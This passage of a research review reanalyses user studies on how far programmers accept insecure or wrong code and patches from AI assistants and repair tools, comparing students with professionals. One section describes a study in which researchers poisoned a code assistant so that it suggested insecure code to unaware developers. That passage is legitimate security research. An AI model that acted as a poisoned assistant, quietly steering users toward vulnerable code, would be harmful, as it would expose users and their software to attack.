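The two studies' opposite preferences (35% and 68% for ChatGPT) also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different questions and grading standards. The Java questions came from discussions that developers had cited in real projects, and all of them predated the end of ChatGPT's training data. They are probably closer to the popular, older questions on which the first study also found ChatGPT more reliable. In the first study, one wrong statement was enough for graders to mark an answer incorrect.

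Most of the 30 raters, whom the researchers recruited through their own institution and personal networks, were not very experienced. Twenty had one or two years of Java experience, eight had three to five, and two had six to ten. The two most experienced raters were in the same group of five, which rated ChatGPT's answers incorrect 11 times out of 50, more than any other group. Their experience might explain this, but each group rated a different set of questions, and if the answers were mostly correct, some of those 11 verdicts may have been wrong.

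### Security flaws with and without an assistant

Perry and colleagues had 47 people write code instead of judging answers. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. For each task, the table lists the share of each group whose solution had no security mistakes.

| Task | With assistant | Without | A typical flaw |
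|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | A trivially weak cipher |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | Unsafe random numbers |
| Open files only in `/safedir` (Python) | 12% | 29% | Ignoring `..` or symbolic links |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | SQL injection |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | Integer overflow |

Participants who had the assistant did worse than those who didn't on four of the five tasks. The harm was clearest on the encryption task, where about half of the assisted participants wrote a plainly insecure solution, compared with two of the 14 participants without the assistant (p = 0.017).

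The participant who accepted the flawed `/safedir` check was a graduate student who had programmed as a hobby for 12 years and had not taken a security class. Most people who solved that task securely either knew to resolve the path first or learned it by searching the web. The researchers suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. If so, part of the harm came from not reading the documentation.

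The best-known result concerns SQL injection, an attack in which someone types text into a form and the database runs part of it as a command. The assistant often wrote code that allows this, because it pasted the user's text directly into the database query. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted solutions were vulnerable, against 7% of the unassisted ones (p = 0.041). But their results table lists 21% of the unassisted solutions as insecure, which they define for this task as vulnerable to SQL injection. The unassisted group had 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three. With three, the same test gives a p of about 0.3.

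On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. The gap was large among people whose encryption code was insecure. Those with the assistant rated their agreement that they had solved the task securely at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. So at least on this task, the people without AI were more aware that something was wrong.

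### What the regression can say about experience

Only 15% of the 47 participants were professionals, and 87% were aged 18 to 24. The regression nevertheless includes years of programming. Across all five tasks together, it gives these estimates:

| Factor | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Having the assistant | −0.63 | 0.056 |
| No security class | −0.65 | 0.049 |
| Not a student | −0.82 | 0.113 |
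| Years of programming | 1.73 | 0.059 |

A coefficient of −0.63 means that the assistant cut the odds of a secure answer by about 47%. This effect and the benefit of experience both just miss the usual threshold of 0.05, with p-values of 0.056 and 0.059. The evidence that experienced programmers wrote more secure code is therefore nearly as strong as the evidence that the assistant did harm. The regression can't show whether experience reduced that harm, because it has no interaction term.

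The estimate for experience is also fragile because it depends heavily on two participants, who had 44 and 48 years of experience when nobody else had more than 15. Perry and colleagues don't give the unit they used for years of experience, but it can't be one year, because five more years of programming would then multiply the odds of a secure answer by more than 5,000. They probably rescaled the range from the least experienced participant (1 year) to the most experienced (48 years). If so, ten extra years raise the odds by about 45%.

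They also distort the comparison between the groups. Both were in the group with the assistant, which raises that group's average experience to 7.7 years, compared with 6.4 in the other group. But that group's median was lower, at four years against six. Part of the raw difference in security could therefore reflect experience, and an adjustment that treats every year as equally valuable may not remove that part.

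The regression estimates that participants who weren't students did worse than students with the same number of years of experience, though this could easily be chance. The two groups also overlap in background, since 21 of the 40 students said they had professional programming experience, presumably from internships or part-time jobs in many cases.

The separate regressions for each task are inconclusive because no coefficient is significant after the researchers' correction for multiple testing. The assistant's effect on encryption, for example, has a p-value of 0.018, above the threshold of 0.01. The researchers also don't mention adjusting the pooled analysis for the fact that each person contributed up to five answers. If they didn't, its p-values are probably somewhat too small.

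### The seven professionals

The paper's appendix lists seven participants who weren't students, six of whom had access to the assistant. Any estimate of the assistant's effect on professionals would therefore compare six people with one. Four of the six had only four to seven years of programming experience. The other two were the veterans, and the paper uses both as examples of people who accepted flawed output.

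One veteran programmer, with 48 years of experience, a doctorate and a security class, asked the assistant for encryption code. The assistant proposed a good method that also produces a tag, a short value that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. But the proposed code didn't return the tag, and the participant concluded that the tag was unnecessary. The other veteran, with 44 years of experience and no security class, asked for code to sign a message. The code failed because of a missing import. The participant fixed this, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the code, which was still insecure.

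These cases show that decades of programming don't guarantee protection, but not that the veterans were as vulnerable as everyone else. Only one of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a fully secure solution to the signing task, so failing it is almost no evidence about the effect of experience. On the encryption task, the missing tag made the solution only "partially secure", which counts as a success in the regression, and about half of the assisted group did worse.

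Security training may matter more than years. The researchers counted how many of the assistant's outputs participants copied into their own code:

| Task | Copied, no security experience | Copied, security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| `/safedir` | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| SQL | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

People with security experience copied much less from the AI on the encryption and SQL tasks, but no less on the others. This partly fits the optimists' prediction that expertise helps with the particular flaws a person has learned about, since introductory security courses commonly teach SQL injection. But the figures include secure outputs as well as insecure ones, so they don't show whether people with security training recognised the bad outputs or just preferred to write their own code. Only ten of the participants who used the AI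 had taken a security class, and the paper doesn't break down copying by years of programming.

Copying is also an incomplete measure of trust, because people can retype or adapt an idea instead. Of the secure solutions, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. People may have had to repair its output to make it secure, or those who knew enough to write secure code may have had less use for it.

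### Two studies that found less harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 people, nearly all of them students, two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half had suggestions from code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model. C programmers manage memory by hand, so mistakes are common and can let an attacker crash or take over a program.

The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether the assistant raised the number of severe bugs per line of code by more than 10%. Among functions that compiled, they could rule out an increase that large (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, they narrowly missed the usual threshold for ruling it out (p = 0.06), though the assisted group's average rate was up to 22% lower. The second result matters more for over-trust because developers are likely to keep code that passes its tests.

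The result also depends on how one counts bugs. The assisted students wrote more code and had a slightly higher number of severe bugs per function than the others (2.21 against 2.09 among functions that compiled). So this study doesn't show a clear benefit, but it makes a large increase in bugs unlikely for this task.

Finding little extra harm doesn't rule out a lot of over-trust, because the assisted students accepted many bad suggestions but might well have made similar mistakes without help. Suggestions from the assistant, accepted as they were or with edits, made up 34% of the assisted group's lines and 36% of its bugs, so the assistant's code was about as buggy as what the students wrote themselves. Sandoval and colleagues traced one dangerous bug, in which the program keeps using an item's name after another part may have freed the memory that holds it. Of the 24 assisted students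 who had this bug in their final code, 22 had received it as a suggestion from the assistant, and 20 had accepted it at least once. These counts don't give a wrong-acceptance rate, because they leave out anyone who saw the suggestion and ended up without the bug.

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tested GitHub's commercial assistant on 25 people, of whom 19 were graduate students, four undergraduates and two professionals. Each person wrote two C programs, one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. The researchers told them to write secure code, then scored each program from 0 to 100 by how many of the possible vulnerabilities it avoided. The average score was 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without. People with Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder problem, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one.

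Only 17 people produced working solutions to both problems. Eight did better with Copilot and nine without it. With so few people and scores this spread out, the true average effect could plausibly be a gain or a loss of ten points. Most participants were using Copilot for the first time, so they had little chance to learn where it tends to fail or to become complacent about it.

The programming language may explain much of the apparent disagreement with Perry and colleagues. The other two studies used only C, which was the only language in which Perry's group found no clear harm. Their assistant often answered the C task in JavaScript, and nobody copied its output. Students also write many memory bugs in C without help, so a mediocre assistant has less room to make their code worse. In the Python tasks, a web search could lead people to a safe library or the right function, so an assistant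 that seems to make the search unnecessary can do more harm. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in their models, time limits and instructions.

### How few professionals there were

| Study | People | Professionals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 | 1 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 | 7 | codex-davinci-002 |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 | None listed | code-cushman-001 |
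| Asare and colleagues | 25 | 2 | GitHub Copilot |
| Kabir, Hassan and colleagues | 30 | Not stated | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |

The studies are decent evidence that programmers in general, or at least young ones at universities, accept plausible but wrong output fairly often. They did so both when judging answers and when writing code, even when they could run the code. Whether they did worse with the assistant than alone depended on the task.

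There is very little evidence about professionals. The four studies that state participants' occupations had 142 participants, of whom ten were professionals, and nine of those ten worked with AI output. If a reanalysis found that three of the nine had accepted a wrong answer, the 95% interval for the rate among professionals would run from roughly 12% to 65%, even ignoring that their tasks were quite different. Only two professionals in any of the studies are identified as having more than ten years of programming experience.

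Researchers often defend using students as stand-ins for developers. Sandoval and colleagues cite earlier work in which students and professionals did about equally well on measures of code quality and in security-aware coding. That is a reasonable defence for a study of whether an assistant adds bugs to C programs. But the dispute here is over whether experience changes how people handle AI output, and treating students as a fair substitute for experienced developers assumes that it doesn't.

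All of these models are also long superseded. Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Since they chose only questions that GPT-3.5 had failed, this doesn't give an overall error rate for GPT-4, let alone for current models. The 52% of answers with errors and the many database queries open to injection attacks came from the assistants of 2022 and 2023. People's readiness to accept a fluent wrong answer may have changed less, but these studies measured it when most participants had barely used such tools.

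## Professionals offered insecure code while they program

Four later studies recruited mainly working developers and compared them by experience. Only one deliberately offered them insecure code. Most of its participants who had a code-generating assistant used that code, and years of experience made no clear difference. In the largest study, which used an ordinary assistant, people who had programmed for longer wrote slightly more secure code, but this conflicts with the other result less than it seems to.

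### An assistant set up to suggest insecure code

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which the researchers set up an AI assistant to suggest code they knew was insecure. They recruited 30 professionals from three companies, which had over 30,000, about 400 and 60 employees. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. The other 18 mostly built tools that analyse compiled programs, so they had some exposure to security too.

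Ten people had a code-generation tool, which wrote whole snippets from a description in English. Ten had a code-completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed, and ten had no AI. The researchers had altered the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code for the study's tasks. They didn't tell participants this, or that the study was about security.

Everyone had three tasks in Python. They had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and find the internet address of a website by running a system command. The researchers then checked the code for four flaws:

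| Flaw in the finished code | Code generation | Code completion | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

A constant key sits in the code itself, so anyone who reads the code can decrypt the data. The weak encryption mode turns identical blocks of data into identical output, which reveals patterns. Command injection is like SQL injection, except that the operating system runs the attacker's text. (One person without AI failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine.)

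The difference between the groups was highly significant, but the published test treated all 118 security choices as independent, although only 30 people made them. Comparing people instead avoids this problem, and the difference is still significant. Seven of the ten people with the code-generation tool had all four flaws in their code, compared with one of the ten without AI (p ≈ 0.02).

In the code-generation group, 33 of the 40 choices (83%) ended with the flaw that the tool had suggested. This is close to a wrong-acceptance rate, but not exactly one, because one participant never asked the tool for help with the system command. The completion group's figure, 13 of 40, is an even weaker measure of judgement. Five of its ten participants pasted code from web pages, which triggered no suggestions from the tool. Three others retyped what they had found online and mostly ignored the tool.

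### Accepting a bad suggestion and being worse off for it

In the database task, nine people with the code-generation tool wrote vulnerable code, and all nine had used its suggestion. But nine of the ten people without AI also wrote vulnerable code, so although those with the tool over-trusted it, they would probably have done just as badly without it.

Databases were also the most familiar topic. Most participants used SQL regularly at work and felt more confident about that task than about the other two, but 26 of the 30 left their code open to SQL injection.

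On the other tasks, people without AI wrote safer code, but often not because they knew more about security. Four started from the same web page, which happened to have a safe encryption example. Others followed the official documentation, which recommended a safe mode. Eight avoided command injection because they left a setting at its safe default. So the experiment partly compared the AI, a bad source of code, with better sources. If most people copy from whatever source they have, differences in skill would have little effect on the result.

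Only three people in the code-generation group wrote any secure code, and they had different reasons. One declined to use the tool for the system command, because starting with it made other solutions harder to think of. Another wasn't sure that the tool was reliable and told the researchers, "If I knew these tools worked for sure, I'd be totally okay" with using its code. That is strictness, and this person might have refused good code as well. The third, a security specialist, recognised the dangers of injection and protected against them in both tasks. (The protection against command injection was thin. It blocked only two special characters, and a stricter grader might have failed it.)

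This third person had one year of experience.

### Recounting the comparison by experience

Oh and colleagues divided the participants at four years of experience and wrote that the less experienced "appeared to write more secure code". Some of the percentages they print don't match their counts. For example, they write that four of the 13 less experienced developers used a secure key and give this as 69%, but it is 31%. Their counts for command injection also add up to 13 cases, while their table of participants shows 14. Working back from the people they name elsewhere, the missing case must belong to the more experienced group. A recount gives:

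| Flaw in the finished code | Under 4 years | 4 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Constant encryption key | 9 of 13 (69%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 4 of 13 (31%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| SQL injection | 11 of 13 (85%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Command injection | 6 of 13 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Overall, 58% of the less experienced developers' choices were insecure, compared with 67% for the more experienced. This is weak evidence that experience makes developers more likely to choose insecure code. Even in encryption modes, where the two groups differed most, a gap at least as large would arise by chance almost half the time if experience made no difference (p ≈ 0.45).

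The split by experience also includes the people who had no AI tool, so it mixes the effect of experience with the effect of AI access. Five of the seven secure keys came from that group. Of the 20 people with a tool, only two used a secure key, one on each side of the four-year cutoff.

The researchers also compared the experience of developers who had rejected the tool's suggestions for both the key and the mode. Of these seven, five were less experienced and only two were more experienced. But six of the seven had the completion tool, and all six had pasted or retyped code from the web. They may never have considered the suggestions, so the comparison is better evidence of where people got their code than of who could recognise a flaw.

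For each task, the researchers also tested whether years of programming correlated with the success of the manipulated suggestions. They found no significant correlation and don't report the coefficients. If they used only the 20 people who had a tool, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.59 or stronger, which would be remarkably strong for a measure as crude as years of programming. With all 30 people, the threshold would be about 0.49.

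It's also unclear what "experience" meant here. The participants had programmed for ten years on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 years. If 13 of the 30 had programmed for less than four years, the standard deviation would have to be larger. Perhaps the average includes all programming, while the four-year split is based only on paid work.

### Security specialists did no better overall

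Each group included four security specialists. Counting every choice in the table of participants gives these shares of insecure choices:

| Group | Specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 12 of 16 (75%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Code completion | 13 of 16 (81%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| No AI | 9 of 16 (56%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

Specialists did worse than the others in two of the three groups. One of those groups had no AI, so how specialists handled bad suggestions can't fully explain their worse results.

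The difference in this table between how the AI tools affected specialists and other developers is probably mostly noise, because it changes direction between two similar tools and each figure for specialists comes from four people. Compared with having no AI, insecure choices with the code-generation tool were 60 percentage points higher among the other developers but only 19 points higher among specialists, which could suggest that specialists were better protected. With the completion tool, however, they were 25 points higher among specialists and 14 points higher among the others.

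In interviews, most specialists turned out to know about the security issues in the tasks, and some had guessed that the study was about security. But many didn't know much about encryption, which is a separate subject from, say, finding flaws in compiled programs. They also said they had concentrated on getting the code to work in the limited time. One explained, "I'm so rushed to finish the solution".

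Participants earned $12, and the code would never go into a real product, so they might have been more careful at work. But deadlines at work can also be tight, and developers there have more code to review than three short functions.

### More years and slightly safer code with ordinary Gemini

Jost and colleagues did not modify the assistant. They recruited 159 participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Ninety-one were freelance developers, 37 worked in industry and 18 were students. The participants had programmed for a mean of 6.5 years and a median of five. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security, then scored the 138 working solutions from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five common flaws a solution avoided.

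The paper reports two estimates of the benefit of one standard deviation of extra programming experience, or about five years. The odds ratio is 1.43 in the text (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.81) and 1.23 in the regression table (1.05 to 1.45).

The smaller figure fits the rest of the data better. Years of experience had a correlation of 0.2 with the security score, and scores had a standard deviation of about one point, so five more years of experience was associated with about 0.2 more points out of 5. An odds ratio of 1.23 implies a gain of about 0.25 points, while 1.43 implies about 0.45. This isn't proof, because the raw correlation doesn't adjust for the other factors in the regression. With either figure, experience helped, but five more years didn't come close to making the code secure, since the average solution passed about two of the five checks.

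Security experience didn't measurably help, perhaps partly because people's reports of their own security background are a poor guide to what they know. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, Oh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between self-reported security background and scores on a short security quiz.

Eleven of the participants who had Gemini told Jost and colleagues that they had used their knowledge or experience to judge its suggestions. The researchers suggest that this checking might explain why experienced people wrote safer code. If so, experience should matter more for people who had Gemini than for those who had no AI suggestions to check, but the researchers' regression can't show whether it did.

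Gemini's help was also no worse than what people managed alone:

| Flaw in the finished code | No AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 18.7% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 10.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 75.5% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 94.5% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 84% |

(Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Cross-site request forgery lets a malicious website send requests in a user's name.)

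People with Gemini stored passwords more safely and had about half as many SQL injection flaws, while the other three flaws hardly changed. The overall difference between the groups wasn't significant. The study showed no sign that Gemini did harm, so a participant who followed it uncritically may have been no worse off.

Some participants reported bad suggestions, including one that stored passwords in plain text. On average, people in both Gemini groups said they had adopted a little over half of its suggestions. The researchers had only the finished code, so they couldn't tell which suggestions people had accepted or how many of those were insecure. The study therefore doesn't show how often participants, experienced or not, accepted insecure suggestions.

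### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Oh and colleagues found no benefit from experience, but their experiment was too small to reliably detect the significant benefit that Jost and colleagues found. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 194 people. With 20 people the chance of a significant result is about 13%, and with 30 it is about 18%. So even if experience helped equally in both experiments, Oh and colleagues would most likely have found no significant correlation.

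Their data don't rule out such an effect either. In the recount, the odds of a secure choice were 0.68 times as high for more experienced developers as for less experienced ones. A rough 95% confidence interval is 0.32 to 1.45, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person making up to four choices. The interval includes both a substantial disadvantage from experience and a benefit like the 1.23 in the larger study.

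The studies also differed in their instructions and setting. Jost and colleagues told participants to pay attention to security and gave them two days to submit, while Oh and colleagues did not mention security and observed participants in a lab. Among participants working without AI, 21% in Jost's study left their code open to SQL injection, compared with 90% in Oh's. The programs were different, but the instructions may well explain some of this gap. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Serafini and colleagues that likewise found that security prompts made developers use less insecure AI code. Perhaps experienced developers know more about security but use this knowledge only when they have a reason to think about it.

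The quality of the AI's advice matters even more, and a simple model shows how:

share of secure code = r × a + (1 − r) × s

Here r is the share of the work on which a developer follows the AI, a is how often the AI's code is secure, and s is how often the developer's own code is secure. Suppose juniors write secure code 40% of the time and seniors 60%, and both follow the AI for 80% of the work. If the AI's suggestions are never secure, juniors fall to 8% and seniors to 12%. If the suggestions are secure 60% of the time, juniors rise to 56% and seniors stay at 60%.

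| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 60% |
| AI that is never secure | 8% | 12% |
| AI that is secure 60% of the time | 56% | 60% |

With either assistant, the gap between juniors and seniors shrinks from 20 points to 4, because both groups mostly submit the same AI's code. A 4-point gap would be almost impossible to detect in a small study. This could have happened in Oh and colleagues' code-generation group, where people kept the suggested flaw in 83% of choices. The gap was more likely to appear in the larger study, where a third of the participants had no AI and the rest adopted only some of its suggestions.

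The model also shows a problem with using finished code to measure over-trust. In this example, both groups follow both assistants equally. But the bad assistant lowers seniors' results by 48 points and juniors' by only 32, which could make seniors seem more gullible. They could also seem more resistant, because the better assistant helps juniors by 16 points and doesn't help seniors. An interaction effect can therefore come entirely from how well people code on their own. To find out who trusts the AI more, researchers have to record what people accept.

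People with security expertise may be stricter with AI output, which would help when the output is bad and hurt when it is good. Among people with paid Gemini in Jost and colleagues' study, those with security experience scored lower than those without it. If the difference is real, they might have followed Gemini less, even when it was right. In Oh and colleagues' code-generation group, specialists also kept fewer of the suggested flaws than others did (11 of 16 choices, compared with 22 of 24). But specialists with the completion tool kept more of the suggested flaws than the others, so this explanation is only a guess.

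Neither study gave people a mix of secure and insecure suggestions and recorded which ones they accepted, so their data can't be used to measure sensitivity, even if pooled.

### Who notices a problem nobody mentioned

Bappy and colleagues watched developers work with a more recent assistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, between November 2025 and January 2026. They interviewed 15 professionals about security and then asked them to do a programming task with the assistant, which one declined. The other 14 chose between adding a feature, starting a new project and fixing a bug, and the task instructions did not mention security.

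Only two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One, with about two years of experience, saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other, with three years, fixed the original bug and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. It raised the risk of attacks that overload the server, which the developer hadn't thought of.

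The researchers divided participants into three cohorts, according to whether they began their careers before, during or after the spread of AI coding tools. One of six developers succeeded in the first cohort, one of four in the second and none of four in the third. The researchers correctly concluded that cohort didn't reliably predict security performance, but with only two successes, hardly any factor could have done so.

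The study also can't show how developers with long experience would have done, because no participant had more than five years. Two people in the "pre-AI" cohort had only two years. Participants also chose their own tasks, so they didn't all have the same problems to notice.

Its more useful evidence compares what people know with what they do. In the interviews, participants with more years of experience tended to describe security risks more precisely. But none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, even though they had just been talking about it. (One passage in the paper says 12 of the 14 left it out.) An employer who judged these developers by how well they talked about security would probably have overestimated the more experienced ones.

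One participant was satisfied with the assistant's result in the study but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". Some apparent over-trust may therefore be people not caring about code that nobody will use. This objection applies to all four studies, though people can also overestimate how careful they are at work.

### Whether professionals know that their code is insecure

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to judge their own code. They recruited 44 developers through another freelancing website, all with at least a year of Java experience. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission through Google's sign-in system and count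 the unread messages in their inbox. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server they meant to contact, so an attacker could impersonate that server with a valid certificate for another server.

After each task, the developers rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. The researchers counted disagreement as recognising that their code was insecure. Developers recognised this in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Most professionals didn't recognise that their code was insecure even without AI, so Copilot alone doesn't explain the lack of awareness.

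Developers with less programming experience tended to have less accurate beliefs about how secure their code was. This trend wasn't significant either, and the researchers don't report its size.

If the trend is real, experience may make people better at judging code. But every solution was insecure, so the more experienced developers might just have been more modest about their own work.

Although a check would have taken little effort, only two people deliberately brought up security with Copilot, and both had rated themselves as highly familiar with it. One asked for a security review of the sign-in code and received several recommendations, but didn't act on them. The other asked Copilot to double-check its connection code, and Copilot removed a serious flaw that would have made the program trust any certificate.

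The researchers later added a similar request to 38 of the saved conversations. On the connection task, Copilot then fixed 13 of the 14 cases in which the code allowed outdated encryption, and 42% of the cases with no check on the server's name. Accepting those flaws looks like over-trust, since one more sentence to Copilot would often have exposed them. The same request helped much less on the sign-in task, where Copilot never mentioned several of the problems. A developer who asked for a review there and got a reassuring answer could have trusted the code more as a result.

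On the sign-in task, more experienced developers were significantly more likely to produce working code (p = 0.041), and so were people who had used that system before (p = 0.046). This fits the optimists' expectation that experience helps most with faults that show up quickly, because a program that can't sign in fails the first time someone runs it. The study doesn't rule out a security benefit from experience, because most of the flaws it looked for appeared in either every solution or almost none, which left little room for experienced developers to do better.

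## Professionals judging machine-generated patches

In four experiments with machine-generated patches, people often accepted a wrong patch as a fix. They should have been harder to fool than someone busy programming with an assistant, because they could give the patch their full attention. Only one of the experiments included a sizeable group of professionals. The fixes they submitted were correct more often than the students', but there is no clear sign that bad patches misled them less.

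### How a wrong patch can pass every test

Automated program repair tools propose patches for bugs. A typical tool starts with a program that fails at least one test, tries many changes, and reports one that makes every test pass. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun explain in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (2024) that this search is feasible because people usually fix bugs with small changes, so the tool can try only programs that closely resemble the broken one, and because other software can estimate which lines are probably at fault.

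Tests check only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a patch can pass every test and still leave the bug in place for other inputs, or break something that nobody tested.

Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, used a bug of this kind in PHP's function for comparing parts of strings. The caller can set how many characters to compare. The faulty code cuts that number to whatever is left of the first string, so the function can report that "abc" and "abcd" are equal. A repair tool called Prophet proposed this patch:

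```c
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(ht == 4)) {
    len = s1_len - offset;
}
```

In PHP's source code, `ht` is the number of arguments in the call. The patch therefore skips the faulty line when the caller passes exactly four arguments, and all the tests pass. If the caller adds a fifth argument, which makes the function ignore case, the bug comes back. The correct fix is to delete the whole `if` statement.

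Language models also write patches that pass tests but are wrong. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classified the errors in language models' repairs and found that 16.38% of them were in patches that passed every test the developers had written. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), 504 machine-written patches passed the tests that reproduced the original bug, but a language model judge classified 219 of them (43.5%) as invalid. The judge was sometimes wrong. It reported compilation errors in five patches that must have compiled, since they had passed the tests.

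Reviewers usually run the tests as a quick check, but this is useless with these patches. The reviewer has to work out what the code should do and think of an input that the tests missed. This tests judgement more directly than writing code with an assistant, where people may never consider whether a suggestion is right. Optimists would also expect experience to help with this task.

### Debugging with one suggested patch

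Eladawy and colleagues asked 40 people to fix four bugs each, drawn from nine real bugs in open-source Java projects, with about 30 minutes per bug. For one bug, participants had only the project's tests. For the other three, they also had a suggested patch, which was the project's own fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a wrong patch from a repair tool. All the suggested patches passed the tests. The researchers didn't reveal where a patch came from or whether it was right, but they warned participants that a patch could pass every test without fixing the bug.

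The table shows what participants submitted:

| Suggestion | Correct | Wrong but passes the tests | Fails a test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong machine patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct machine patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Project's own fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows add up to more than 40 because the two patches were identical for one bug, so the researchers counted nine attempts in both rows.)

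Correct machine patches raised the share of attempts that ended in a correct fix from 38% without a suggestion to 98%, making success about 2.6 times as likely. The paper reports this as an increase of 14,000%, but that figure refers to the odds of success, which become very large when nearly everyone succeeds.

Of the 40 attempts made with a wrong patch, 27 (68%) ended in a wrong submission that passed the tests, compared with six without a suggestion (p < 0.0001). Correct fixes fell from 15 to 8, but the evidence for this drop was weaker (p = 0.08).

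Much of the increase in wrong submissions probably came from people who would otherwise have submitted nothing, since the number of attempts without a patch fell from 15 to 3. Counting only correct fixes understates the harm. A team can see that a bug still needs fixing when a developer gives up on it, but will probably close the bug report if the developer submits a wrong patch that passes the tests.

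The 68% is close to a wrong-acceptance rate, but it may include some people who ignored the suggestion and wrote their own wrong patch.

Many participants could tell that something was wrong with the incorrect patches. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the quality of the wrong machine patches 6.05 on average and the correct ones 8.75. One wrote of a wrong patch, "I have this suspicion that the patch was not correct". So some of them erred more by submitting a patch they doubted than by failing to notice a problem.

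Others didn't understand the bug. The researchers read participants' explanations and judged that 30 of the 40 people with a wrong patch showed no real understanding of the bug, compared with 27 of the 89 cases with a correct patch. About three quarters of those who didn't understand the bug submitted the patch anyway, whether it was wrong (23 of 30) or correct (20 of 27), so the patch's correctness made almost no difference to their decision.

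### Worse than knowing only where the bug was

Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) ran a larger experiment of the same kind a decade earlier, in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*. The 95 participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 workers, 20 of them developers, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants tried to fix up to five real bugs, four of them in Mozilla's JavaScript engine Rhino. For each bug, they received the name of the faulty method, a low-quality patch or a high-quality patch.

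| Help | Fixes submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 48% |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 33% |
| High-quality patch | 116 | 71% |

Participants with a low-quality patch did worse than those who knew only where the bug was, even though the patch also showed them where to look. But this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09) in a regression that adjusted for the bug, the type of participant and years of Java experience, while the benefit of high-quality patches was.

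Tao and colleagues called a patch "low-quality" if it ranked lower in an earlier survey, in which 85 developers and students ranked two machine-generated patches for each bug by how acceptable they were. Both patches passed the tests, and the lower-ranked one was not necessarily wrong. Cambronero and colleagues point out that even the high-quality patch was correct for only three of the five bugs. Because the experiment compares better and worse patches, with some wrong ones in both groups, it probably understates the difference between correct and wrong patches.

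Most participants probably didn't just paste in the patch. They spent an average of 16.3 minutes with a low-quality patch and 17.3 minutes with only the method name. The researchers had also warned them that the patches might not work and that they were withholding some extra tests. A bad patch may do harm mainly by sending people in the wrong direction. One participant worried that a patch "can give them the wrong lead" when developers are less experienced.

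For one of the five bugs, the low-quality patch did no harm. It deleted everything inside a loop, and Tao and colleagues suspect that such a crude change made people wary. If so, a subtler wrong patch is more dangerous, as the pessimists would predict.

### Choosing among several patches

Repair tools often find more than one change that passes the tests. Cambronero and colleagues therefore gave people five patches per bug, only one of which was correct. They recruited 12 doctoral students in computer science at MIT, all with at least four years of programming experience. Six received the patches, and the other six were told which line was faulty. Everyone worked on two bugs in C programs, one in PHP and the other in a library for image files.

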